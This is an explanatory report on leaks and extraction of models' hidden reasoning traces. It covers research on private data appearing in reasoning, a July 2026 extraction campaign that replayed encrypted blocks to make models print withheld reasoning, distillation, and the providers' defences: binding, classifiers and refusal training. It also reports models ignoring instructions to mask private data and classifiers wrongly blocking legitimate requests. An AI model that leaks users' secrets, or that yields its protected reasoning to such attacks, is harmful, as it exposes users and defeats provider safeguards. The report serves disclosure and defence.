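Researchers already knew that models repeat private data in their reasoning, because anyone can read the reasoning traces of open models. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented user profiles. Its first author is Tommaso Green, not the Matthew Green who tested replays in May 2026.

Each prompt gave a model a profile with 26 details about a user, such as their age and health conditions. It then described a situation, such as booking a restaurant table, and asked whether the model should share one of these details. The researchers told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real values.

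The eight reasoning models almost never followed the instruction to use placeholders for private data. DeepSeek-R1 complied most often, using a placeholder in about 5% of its traces, while the other seven did so in about 1% or less. Six of the eight models wrote private data in roughly half their traces, and the range across all eight was 19 to 78%. The researchers attribute most of this to simple recall. A model that is asked about the user's age tends to write down the age while deciding whether to share it.

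When the researchers increased the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, three models protected private data in their answers almost 10 percentage points more often on average. But private data also appeared in their reasoning about 12 points more often. This fits the case in which Haiku wrote out the user's key in its reasoning and then left it out of its answer.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same pattern with other people's records. Depending on the model, 3 to 49% of complete replies had protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Some models also translated German, French or Italian records into English as they reasoned, so searching a readable trace for the original words could miss the leaked information.

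These rates are much higher than the 0.3% of blocks in the scan, which covered one collection of logs, because the experiments gave the model private data and tested whether it would leak. Most steps in a published coding session probably involve no private data. The experiments help explain why a secret ends up in the reasoning once an agent has read it.

### How the researchers handled the data

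Panfilov and colleagues say they decoded and labeled the traces in an isolated, secure environment, and deleted all the recovered secrets as soon as they had classified and counted them. The paper includes partly masked examples, so they must have kept some excerpts for longer. The first pass used an Anthropic model, so traces from OpenAI's models also went through a service running that model.

Before publishing, the researchers shared their preliminary findings with the model providers, as well as Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, so that these companies could protect the affected users. The paper does not describe any attempt to contact the users directly.

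The researchers call the scan a demonstration, and it was not meant to estimate how common such leaks are. They did not search every public log. They expect leaks to be more common in private logs, because agents running on people's own computers or inside online services are more likely to handle sensitive information. Private logs are also plentiful. jqit_suwa's computer alone held 5,419 thinking blocks, so about 58 such computers would hold as many as the scan covered.

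### Whether older blocks can still be read

The paper reported that the attacks no longer worked. In *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (2026), Becker, of the security firm Xint, says that his team's own tests in August confirmed this for OpenAI. However, a week after the paper appeared, TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces* (2026) still said that the reasoning "can be decrypted with minimal effort".

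Becker's team also found another way to recover reasoning from OpenAI's models, and this method worked until October 23. The August repair had therefore not made all encrypted reasoning unreadable. The team used blocks they had generated themselves, so their result does not show that anyone could still read a stranger's published log.

A provider can now tie each new block to its account or conversation, but it cannot add that information to blocks already published in session logs. Panfilov and colleagues say that the only lasting remedy is to retire the old encryption keys and refuse every block made with them. That would also stop customers from resuming saved sessions with their earlier reasoning.

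Neither Panfilov and colleagues nor Becker says that any provider has done this. Google's statement that its signatures never expire suggests that it has kept its old keys. The published method had stopped working by August 2026, but nobody has shown that the old blocks are permanently unreadable. Anyone who saved a copy could try to decode the blocks if another flaw appears, and someone may have already decoded them before the repairs.

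### Advice for people who share logs

Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing every encrypted reasoning block from a log before publishing it if the agent had access to any private information. Since it is hard to be sure what an agent has read, removing the blocks from every public log is safer. This removes no readable text, but it prevents readers from continuing the run with the model's earlier reasoning. The developer can keep a private copy for that.

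The researchers also warn against keeping raw logs in shared company folders and private code repositories, even after someone has cleaned the readable text.

Panfilov and colleagues say that users should treat any sensitive information in the reasoning of already public logs as breached. Developers should therefore replace every password, key or token that the agent saw, including those they removed from the readable text. Deleting the log still helps, but it does not remove copies others have downloaded or older versions in a repository's history.

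Names, addresses and dates of birth are harder to deal with than passwords and keys because nobody can simply issue new ones. The best protection is to keep them, and any credentials the task doesn't need, out of the files an agent can open. Telling the agent not to repeat this data is not enough, since the open models mostly did not follow that instruction.

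## The July 2026 campaign to copy OpenAI's hidden reasoning

While Panfilov and colleagues were testing the flaw in July 2026, other people were using it to collect reasoning from OpenAI's models. OpenAI shut the operation down by July 28, about two weeks before the researchers' paper appeared, but did not describe it publicly until September 30. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with adversarial distillation, which is distillation without the provider's permission. It blamed part of the campaign on people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

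### Four weeks of requests

OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the date as July 1. Requests were few at first and increased gradually until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests that fit the same extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. It also identified a related cluster of more than 15,000 users.

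Johnson writes that the number of suspicious users "had climbed" to 15,000 by July 28, about 11,000 more than three days earlier. Many of the additional users were probably already taking part before OpenAI's investigation found them. A user here is an account, and one company can run thousands of them.

On the two busiest days, the average account sent about four requests, so a per-account usage limit would hardly have slowed the campaign. Johnson cites security experts at Google and elsewhere who say Chinese companies buy accounts by the thousand on black and gray markets.

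The total number of requests was not especially large. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 237,209 blocks from OpenAI's models for their scan of public logs, about fifteen times the number of requests OpenAI counted on July 24 and 25.

Some of the 16,000 requests may also have failed. OpenAI says the operators found ways to make hidden reasoning visible, so some succeeded, but Johnson's report doesn't include a success rate. Panfilov and colleagues often needed several tries to recover a block from OpenAI's models, and the operators may have had the same difficulty. If one request in ten had worked, the operators would have collected 1,600 traces in those two days.

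The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got a model to write it out there, using the weakness that the August paper describes. OpenAI called the method "novel", which is only partly true. Green had already reported the replays to OpenAI, though without a reliable way to make a model print the text. The operators may have started from Green's post or found the weakness themselves.

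OpenAI says the operators did not gain direct access to stored user conversations, so they probably worked mostly with blocks from their own accounts. This suits distillation because it lets a competitor choose the questions. The operators could still have used blocks from published session logs, which are already outside OpenAI's servers.

According to Johnson, OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability. Panfilov and colleagues' results for Anthropic and Google support that claim. Johnson also reports that OpenAI shared information about the campaign with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

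### The attribution to Moonshot AI

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot. It did not attribute the rest and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

Other people could have tried the same thing. Green's findings were public, and Panfilov and colleagues were running their own tests in early July. Some of the earliest requests OpenAI noticed may have come from researchers, although neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said so. The figure of 15,000 users therefore can't be taken as the size of Moonshot's operation.

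Johnson observed that OpenAI's post gives no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. When Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, asked for more, OpenAI said it was not sharing additional information "for security reasons". CyberScoop also asked Moonshot for comment, but its article contains no reply.

OpenAI could have good evidence, because it can see payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests across accounts. Publishing the clues that exposed the operators would help them hide next time. The attribution is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it, and Moonshot is a competitor whose models are good enough for many customers and cost much less or nothing.

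OpenAI has a stronger case that a coordinated extraction campaign took place. Its account describes a specific method, and in the same month Panfilov and colleagues independently showed that the method worked.

Press coverage sometimes went further than the evidence. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of improving its own models through wide-scale distillation. OpenAI could observe people collecting reasoning on its servers, but not whether anyone later trained a model on the text. Its phrase "consistent with adversarial distillation" allows for that uncertainty.

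### What a trace adds to training

A developer can train a student model on another model's answers without seeing any reasoning. The reasoning is valuable because of how this training works. The student receives a question, *x*, and a text to imitate, *y*, and the training adjusts the student to make each token of that text more probable, given everything before it. In symbols, it minimizes

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

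Suppose *x* is the August paper's question about the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. If *y* contains only the answer, training pushes the student to write 1627 × 5003 immediately after the question. The student can't factor the number in a single step, so it mostly memorizes this answer, which doesn't help it factor other numbers.

If *y* also contains the trace, the student learns from thousands of small steps, each of which follows from the ones before it. These steps show how the stronger model chose a method, tested a candidate and moved on when the candidate failed. The student can then use the same approach on other numbers and, to some extent, on other kinds of problems.

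A summary is somewhere in between. It may show the student that the stronger model tried small primes first, but it leaves out most of the steps.

OpenAI tested how much this matters in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20. O'Shei (2026) describes the experiment in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, giving some of them exact reasoning traces and others high-level summaries. It began with supervised fine-tuning, the kind of imitation just described, then used a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The students with exact traces did better.

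The result fits how training works, but O'Shei does not report how large the difference was, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its hidden text is worth hiding. The tasks reflect OpenAI's safety argument for secrecy. Skills that help a model defend a computer system can also help it attack one, and a student model may acquire them without the original model's safeguards.

A competitor can get some of the benefit of reasoning traces without stealing any. In trace inversion, researchers train a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from what a provider shows, such as the answer and the summary. In one study, training a student model on reconstructed reasoning raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, from 68.4% to 76.0%, reducing its errors by about a quarter.

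Hiding the trace is therefore only partial protection. A reconstruction can be useful without matching the original wording, as long as its steps lead to the answer. OpenAI compared exact traces with summaries, not reconstructions, so its experiment doesn't show how much more a competitor gains by stealing a trace than by reconstructing one. The difference is probably largest on hard problems, where a reconstruction model may fail to work out the missing steps.

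### The price of 10,000 traces

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that recovering 10,000 traces would have cost about $720, or 7.2 cents each. If every trace had 12,000 tokens, the limit in their accuracy test, the cost would be $6 per million tokens of recovered reasoning.

The researchers' own spending was in a similar range. At 7.2 cents each, the 315,320 blocks in their log scan would have cost about $22,700, and they spent about $30,000 on API fees in total. This check is rough because the blocks varied in length and some companies' models required more attempts than others.

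At the same price, the 16,000 requests of July 24 and 25 would have cost about $1,150. The real cost probably differed, since OpenAI's models were harder to persuade, and the operators may also have had to pay for the accounts and the original reasoning. Almost any AI company could have afforded even ten times that amount.

API prices this low do little to discourage extraction. They also make it harder to infer who was responsible, because a campaign of this size didn't require the resources of a large company. The thousands of accounts are better evidence of an organized operation than the number of requests.

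### Kimi-K3 and the opening of a Claude trace

In their August paper, Panfilov and colleagues also looked for signs that Moonshot had trained a model on Claude's reasoning. They gave Kimi-K3, Moonshot's flagship model, the opening of a trace recovered from Claude Opus 4.8 and let it continue. With that opening, Kimi-K3 wrote more like Claude.

In one example, the models had to calculate the lowest possible energy of four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities, assuming no two photons can share a cavity. Claude began its trace by restating the problem in one clipped sentence, which the researchers gave to Kimi-K3 as the start of its own reasoning.

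Both models then used a standard trick that treats the photons as particles of another kind, and both noted that closing the chain into a ring complicates the problem. The visible answers were more alike than the reasoning. Each began with the heading "Setting Up the Problem" and explained, in nearly the same words, that double occupancy was forbidden. Kimi-K3 had received only the opening of the reasoning, not Claude's answer.

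Early in its reasoning, Kimi-K3 wrongly stated that the formula counted each link between neighboring cavities twice. This error does not appear in the corresponding part of Claude's trace, so Kimi-K3 did not simply reproduce that trace.

The test suggests that Kimi-K3 had learned something of Claude's style, which the opening brought out. One would expect this behavior if Moonshot had trained the model on many texts that began like Claude's traces and ended like Claude's answers.

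There are explanations other than distillation. Language models continue in the style of the text they are given, so almost any model would probably write a little more like Claude after a Claude opening. To separate this tendency from distillation, one would have to show that models never exposed to Claude's output change less. The physics problem also has a textbook solution, which limits how differently two competent models can approach it.

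Even if Kimi-K3 did learn from Claude, it could have done so without stolen reasoning. Claude's answers are widely available online, including in published session logs and training datasets. Anthropic also showed customers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning traces in 2025, so a developer could have collected them without decryption, although using them to train a competing model could have broken Anthropic's terms.

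The test compared Kimi-K3 with Claude, so it provides no evidence about the campaign against OpenAI. The campaign also came too late to explain much about Kimi-K3. Experts were already discussing the finished model on July 23, the day before the campaign's two busiest days, so most of the reasoning collected in July could only have helped a later model.

### Earlier and later accusations

OpenAI's accusation followed several others. In February 2026, Anthropic and Google each reported attempts to copy their models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate in April that Anthropic's report was the most detailed that American companies had released. The report described three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions.

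That is an average of about 670 interactions per account, and the total is a thousand times the number of requests OpenAI counted on July 24 and 25. The two totals measure different things, because Anthropic counted every interaction it judged to be a distillation attempt, many of which may have been ordinary questions and answers, while OpenAI counted requests that fit a particular pattern of extracting hidden reasoning. Toner describes the conduct in the companies' reports as a breach of their terms of service.

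The US government made its own accusations against Chinese developers in April. By July 23, it had specifically accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi-K3. China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. If OpenAI is right about who was behind the core cluster, people working for Moonshot were extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models while the US government was publicly accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic.

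In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory about large-scale distillation by Chinese developers. They name six companies and say these extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They list extracting reasoning among the companies' more advanced tactics. They also say that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3.

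Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so Moonshot would have had at most about six weeks to collect the data and use it. That is enough time for the last stages of training, but not for building most of a large model. Moonshot also probably did not get Fable 5's reasoning through another Claude model, since none of the others that Panfilov and colleagues tested could use Fable 5's blocks.

The advisory's lists of copied models give reason not to treat it as independent confirmation of OpenAI's attribution. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and whose reasoning anyone can read. It includes no OpenAI model newer than the GPT-5 generation of 2025, and nothing in it specifically matches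 the July campaign. The agencies may have much better evidence than they published.

Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation a standard industry technique and says that using closed APIs for it has always been a gray area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models, according to Interconnects, and xAI distilled OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had done this, he replied that AI companies generally distill.

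This is a good argument against treating every use of another company's outputs as theft. It applies less well to the July campaign, because the operators wanted text that OpenAI had withheld and had to defeat the model's safeguards to get it. A developer who trains on answers it has paid for may be breaking a contract, but it received those answers openly.

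## How the providers repaired the design

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had blocked the published recovery method by the time Panfilov and colleagues released their paper on August 10, 2026. The main repair was to bind each block to its original context, so that a server no longer uses it anywhere else. Binding interferes with ordinary work, such as shortening a long conversation, and it cannot stop customers from questioning a model about its reasoning. OpenAI added further defenses against such questioning in November.

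### Disclosure and the first fixes

The researchers also gave full technical details of the attack to the three providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face. According to Panfilov and colleagues, every provider acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. The researchers had run their tests in early July, so the repair took at most about five weeks. Green's report in May had not led the companies to close the gap.

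In their summary on Snyk's research site, Panfilov and colleagues say the providers have "largely" mitigated the flaw by checking blocks more strictly. They give the example of adding a hash of session-specific information to a block, so that it works only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. Customers can see that a replay fails but often can't tell which check stopped it, so this description may not fit all three companies equally well.

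In its September 30 account of the July campaign, OpenAI said that the operators had not broken its encryption or compromised a database. It described its defenses more fully on November 20. Anthropic announced new measures on October 12 and now explains on its help page what its blocks are tied to. The limits on thought signatures described earlier come from Google's cloud documentation, and its rule on switching models is stricter than the one the researchers found in July.

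### How binding works

Panfilov and colleagues propose adding a user identifier, a conversation identifier or both to the data that the encryption protects. They also propose hashing the exact prompt and all the preceding messages into the tag, the block's check value. In the notation used earlier, a provider could do this as follows:

C = Enc(K, N, P, A)

A = H(account, model, all messages before the block)

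H is the hash function that produces the short fingerprint described earlier.

When a client returns a block, the server recomputes A from the login and the request, so it doesn't have to store A and the API can stay stateless. If any part of A differs from the value used to encrypt the block, decryption fails.

Suppose the agent investigating the sales report has produced three blocks. It wrote block 1 after reading the manager's question, block 2 after reading the transfer log, and block 3 after querying the database. Each block has its own A, computed from everything before it.

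| Change to the request | Blocks that fail |
|---|---|
| The manager adds a new question at the end | None |
| The client shortens the transfer log | 2 and 3 |
| The client changes the agent's standing instructions | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The client sends the conversation to another model | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A stranger sends the conversation from another account | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Someone copies block 2 into a new conversation | 2 |
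| The same account resends everything unchanged to the same model | None |

A conversation identifier alone would be weaker than a hash of the messages. In a stateless API, the client has to send the identifier back, so it could attach the same identifier to a different history. A hash prevents this because the server calculates it from the history it receives.

The formula is stricter than what the providers use, because under it customers would lose the earlier reasoning whenever they switched models. A provider can relax it by computing A with the name of the model that wrote the block, which it can read from the block's header. The server then checks whether the requested model may use blocks from that model. Nobody can get around this check by changing the name in the header, because the tag would no longer match.

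Anthropic ties blocks from its newer models to the system instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. If any of these has changed, the server either returns an error or drops the affected blocks, whichever the developer has chosen. The server always drops a block from the wrong model or account without returning an error. A single hash would not allow these different responses, because a failed tag doesn't show which part has changed. Anthropic must therefore check at least some of the conditions separately.

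These rules do not cover Anthropic's older models, which can still read one another's blocks. The company also does not list them among the models that check the history. The researchers' attack stopped working on older models too, so Anthropic probably protects them in some other way, such as by filtering requests.

### Isolation, revocation and monitoring

Panfilov and colleagues also suggest isolating models completely, so that a server rejects every block from a model version other than the one the customer is using. The providers chose looser rules. Anthropic's Opus 5, for example, can read blocks from older Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but those models cannot read its blocks. OpenAI likewise prevents older, less protected model lines from reading its newer models' reasoning. These rules let reasoning move to a model that is probably harder to trick, and customers who upgrade mid-task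 keep their agent's plan.

Revocation would let a provider disable particular blocks after issuing them. If the provider noticed someone replaying a block suspiciously, it could invalidate the block's identifier or key, and other customers would hardly notice. The provider would have to keep a list of revoked identifiers, but the list would take far less space than storing everyone's reasoning.

Anthropic has adopted a similar rule for whole accounts. When an account sends a block that another account produced, the server can omit the block if the original account is "no longer in good standing". This makes it harder for a banned customer to keep using the same blocks from a new account. The rule applies to requests to Fable, Mythos and several other recent models.

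The researchers also recommend looking for accounts that send the same block in many sessions or cause unusually many decryption errors. This would catch a careless attacker, but would have been less useful against the July campaign, which spread its requests over thousands of accounts, so a provider would have had to connect the accounts to see the pattern.

OpenAI now looks for similarities between requests and between accounts, and acts against a whole group at once if it finds a violation, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November 20 document. It takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer. It also shares clues about extraction methods with other AI companies.

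### Refusal training and filters

The researchers also recommend refusal training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse attacks that have succeeded before, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. A customer who asks why an agent chose a certain fix usually wants a sensible account of the decision, and a model that treated every such question as an attack would be of little use.

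OpenAI also uses classifiers, AI models that judge whether a text belongs to a category. One set checks incoming requests for attempts to extract reasoning, and another checks the model's output for leaked reasoning. O'Shei notes that the second set also examines the model's instructions to tools before they reach the customer's software. Otherwise a model could keep its reasoning out of the answer but write it into a database query or a file.

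Anthropic's October measures include a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts. 日本時事新聞 reports that, by the company's own count, reasoning extracted on its platform fell to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the earlier level. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so both the earlier and later counts could omit extraction by methods it doesn't know about.

Anthropic says that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. That is a low rate for a single question, but an agent can make hundreds of requests in one task. If mistakes occurred at random at the full 0.1%, a task with 100 requests would have almost a 10% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. Mistakes are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most tasks would have a lower risk and a few a much higher one. Anthropic also acknowledges that it charges for blocked requests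 and has asked some developers to change their software. OpenAI's document reports improved results but gives no rate of wrongly blocked requests, so it is hard to judge how much its changes disrupt legitimate customers.

OpenAI also changed its rules for customers. Its revised usage policies, in force since November 20, explicitly ban attempts to extract protected reasoning. The ban applies even to people who do this for someone else or do not train a model themselves, so it seems to cover independent security researchers who lack OpenAI's permission. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need prior approval, but companies that only build a model into their own app do not. This could make it harder to buy access anonymously through an intermediary.

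### What binding breaks

Developers had good reasons for changing old messages. A client can save money by shortening a tool's long log after the agent has found the relevant line. It may also replace the first hour of a conversation with a summary to stay within the context window, or change the agent's instructions when the task changes. With binding, the provider can't distinguish these edits from a history that an attacker invented.

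With GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, OpenAI drops the reasoning that follows an edited message. Southern (2026) pointed out the change to developers the next day in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's developer guide *conversation state* also tells clients that send reasoning back to preserve the history that produced it.

If the client shortens the transfer log in the sales report example, the agent keeps the reasoning in block 1 but loses blocks 2 and 3. It still has the three suspects it started with and the result of the database query, but it has to work out again what that result ruled out. On a task with hundreds of steps, a small edit near the beginning could make the agent lose nearly all its earlier reasoning.

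OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of the conversation history without changing what is already there. When a conversation gets too long, it recommends its own compaction feature, which keeps the reasoning that comes afterwards. A provider can allow this because it shortened the history itself and doesn't have to trust the client's version. However, the additional recovery method that Xint disclosed in October 2026 relied on a compaction flaw that OpenAI fixed on October 23, according to Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

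Anthropic gives developers the same basic advice, but lets them choose whether breaking the rule causes an error or drops the reasoning blocks. An error interrupts the agent, which is annoying during a long task, but it alerts the developer that the software is changing old messages. Dropping the blocks keeps the agent running with less of its reasoning. Anthropic's server lists the dropped blocks in its response, so developers can notice the loss if their software checks the list.

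With Claude, switching models causes milder problems because the reasoning becomes available again when the customer switches back. Sometimes Anthropic makes the switch, because it can pass a request that a Claude model refuses to a fallback model. None of the permitted fallback models can read the refusing model's reasoning, so the fallback has to answer from the visible conversation. Once the customer returns to the original model, that model can read the reasoning of both. This is sensible because an attacker might otherwise provoke a refusal to move the reasoning to a less protected model.

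Account binding mainly affects people who share their runs. For Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's server uses a reasoning block only if the request comes from the account that generated it or a linked account. If a researcher publishes a ten-hour Fable 5.2 run and someone at another university continues it from the last step, the second researcher can use all the visible messages and tool results, but the server silently leaves out the reasoning. The continuation may therefore differ from what the original researcher would have gotten, which is a loss for benchmarks that publish their sessions so that others can reproduce them.

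Colleagues are less affected. On Anthropic's own API, an account covers the whole organization, so two employees can pass a run between them. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, the account is an Amazon cloud account, and a company may have several.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 check the history but are not listed among the models with account binding. Someone who downloads a complete, unaltered run from either model can apparently continue it with its reasoning intact. This makes published work easier to reproduce but gives the people who published it less protection.

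OpenAI defends its restrictions partly by citing the distillation experiment described earlier, in which student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries. According to 日本時事新聞, after reinforcement learning and with the largest allowance for reasoning, students trained on exact traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit known software flaws, compared with 26.2% for students trained on summaries. On SEC-bench Pro, another security test, the scores were 38.4% and 30.6%.

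These differences are substantial, but the result on ExploitBench reversed when the students had a much smaller reasoning allowance. Those trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and those trained on exact traces scored 13.6%. Long traces may have taught the students a method that helps only when they have room to use it. The experiment supports hiding the exact text from a well-funded competitor, who can afford long reasoning, more clearly than hiding it in general.

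### OpenAI's test of its new defenses

OpenAI tested how often attackers could still extract reasoning after the changes, using six AI models as the attackers. The models could see only what an outside customer would see, and they adapted their approach to the target's replies. 日本時事新聞 reports the average success rates across all six.

| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated defenses |
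|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

An attacker can try to make the model reveal its reasoning from an earlier request, or include its reasoning about the current request in its answer.

The 54.0% is surprisingly high, since OpenAI had repaired the published flaw in August, before it released GPT-6 Astra in September. The August repair and the test probably concern different attacks. Mascellino reports that, according to Xint, the August measures stopped people from replaying reasoning into other models. They would not have stopped an attacker from asking GPT-6 Astra about its own earlier reasoning, which the model could still read in order to continue its work. Until the November rule, an attacker could probably also rewrite earlier messages to make the request look more acceptable. O'Shei describes the rule as a way to prevent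 this.

The test therefore suggests that OpenAI had blocked one way of recovering the reasoning, but that it was still fairly easy to get by questioning the newest model directly. It does not show that the August attack still worked more than half the time in September.

The improvement is about 270-fold for earlier requests and 25-fold for current ones. Binding can explain part of the first improvement but none of the second, because reasoning from the current request has not yet left the server in a block. The fall from 22.9% to 0.9% must therefore come from refusal training, the classifiers or the new model's general behavior. The two columns differ in both the model and its defenses, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the improved defenses to GPT-6 Astra too, and testing that model before and after the change would be more informative.

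OpenAI tested its own product, and the attackers were AI models using methods that the company could set up in advance. A person with a new idea might do better. OpenAI recommends that other developers record every successful attack and retry them all whenever they change their defenses. This protects well against old mistakes returning, but it cannot reveal a method that nobody has thought of.

Even at the low success rates, a persistent attacker could recover some traces, and a single trace is enough to expose a password. If each of the 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted on July 24 and 25 had been a separate attempt, a success rate of 54.0% would have produced 8,640 traces, compared with 144 at 0.9% and 32 at 0.2%. A competitor would find it hard to train a model on 32 or 144 traces, especially as OpenAI would have more time to notice the failed attempts.

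### Why the model can still reveal its reasoning

The last row of the binding table describes ordinary use. The customer is using the right account and model and has not changed the conversation, so the tag matches and the server decrypts all three blocks. The customer can then add a question at the end, which may be an attempt to make the model write out the blocks' contents.

Encryption cannot prevent this, because the model still has to read the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues therefore warn users never to rely on an encrypted reasoning block to protect confidential information.

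## Whether reasoning should be encrypted, kept on the server, deleted or shown

The repairs left the basic design in place, so customers still store reasoning they cannot read. Panfilov and colleagues ask whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all, and find evidence on both sides. A provider could instead keep the reasoning on its own server, delete it or show it to the customer.

### Encrypted blocks held by the client

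Encrypted blocks suit organizations that cannot let a provider store their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that requiring customers to let the provider keep financial records, health data or confidential business plans often conflicts with their security obligations. Encryption also lets a model reason about harmful material without passing it on, which Panfilov and colleagues consider an advantage.

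Their main objection is that customers carry data they cannot inspect. They write that a design that hides users' data from the users themselves but leaves it open to strangers "provides neither privacy nor security". Binding has since dealt with much of the danger from strangers, but a company that has to find and delete one person's data still can't search its encrypted blocks for that person's name.

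The researchers suggest that providers should at least tell customers when personal information enters the hidden reasoning. A server could check for this while it has the trace in plain text, then return a warning with the block, without storing anything. But the warnings might be too frequent to be useful. In the scan of public logs, the first pass flagged about 26 blocks for every one that the second pass confirmed.

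Encrypted blocks, like reasoning stored on the server, also make it harder to change providers. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, points out that developers cannot translate a block for another company's model. If the shop moved its sales report investigation from GPT to Claude, Claude would receive the transfer log and the database result, but not the list of suspects. The developer could ask GPT for a written handover, which would preserve its conclusions but only reconstruct its reasoning.

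### Traces stored by the provider

Panfilov and colleagues call server storage a robust remedy, since a published log would contain only an identifier. Coffey and Mital also prefer it for convenience, because OpenAI keeps track of the conversation for the developer. The server must still check which account is using an identifier, or a stranger could copy one from a log and continue the conversation. Customers could still question the model about its stored reasoning.

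The researchers object that this design would add storage costs and make the API much more complicated. But at the 40 kilobytes per trace estimated earlier, a billion traces would take up only about 40 terabytes, and OpenAI and Google already run the necessary databases for customers who allow storage.

The conflict with zero data retention is more serious. One possible compromise comes from Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026. The system is designed to look for misuse across several requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in a version OpenAI was still developing, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

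A provider could store reasoning in a similar way, but customer-held keys protect content from the provider, while encrypted reasoning blocks protect it from the customer. To do both, the provider could encrypt each trace with its own key and then with the customer's, so that neither could read the stored copy alone. Some customers might still refuse, since their rules may forbid storing data outside their own systems, even if it is encrypted.

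Anthropic has less need for a compromise on its most capable models because of its 30-day retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it must be able to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers". It could apparently store the models' reasoning for the same 30 days without breaking any promise to those customers.

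Goedecke doesn't object to OpenAI's secrecy, but finds it "a bit underhanded" to promote server storage as a simpler and more flexible way to use a model. Coffey and Mital are fairly open about the link to secrecy, since their article lists continuing the reasoning without exposing it as one of the API's purposes. Goedecke's criticism is fair where OpenAI mentions only speed and convenience.

### Deletion after each response

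Panfilov and colleagues also ask whether hidden reasoning is worth the trouble. A provider could delete the reasoning once the model has answered, which would leave nothing to leak from a log or for a model to repeat later. Some already allow this. Recent Qwen models, for example, have a setting that determines whether earlier reasoning stays in the conversation.

A fault in Claude Code shows how deleting reasoning can go wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in March 2026 the company decided to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The server would have to process the conversation again anyway, so shortening it would save time and money. Because of a bug, the software deleted all but the latest reasoning block at every later turn. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning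 from the current task was deleted.

Users noticed that Claude had started forgetting things, repeating itself and making odd choices of tools. The deletions also stopped the server from reusing earlier computations, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, after more than a week of looking for the cause.

This accident happened in a widely used product, so it is better evidence about ordinary work than a benchmark would be. The size of the effect is unclear, because Anthropic gives no figure for the bug alone and two other changes also made Claude Code worse that spring. But the accident fits the earlier experiments, in which most models did better when they had their previous reasoning.

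Deleting the trace only after the final answer would avoid much of the harm, because the model no longer needs its plan for the current task. But the trace would still have to be stored somewhere while the client ran each tool. In a stateless API, the provider would have to send it to the client, encrypted or readable, and the client could save a copy. Deletion therefore replaces the other designs only for questions the model can answer in a single response.

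### Traces shown to the customer

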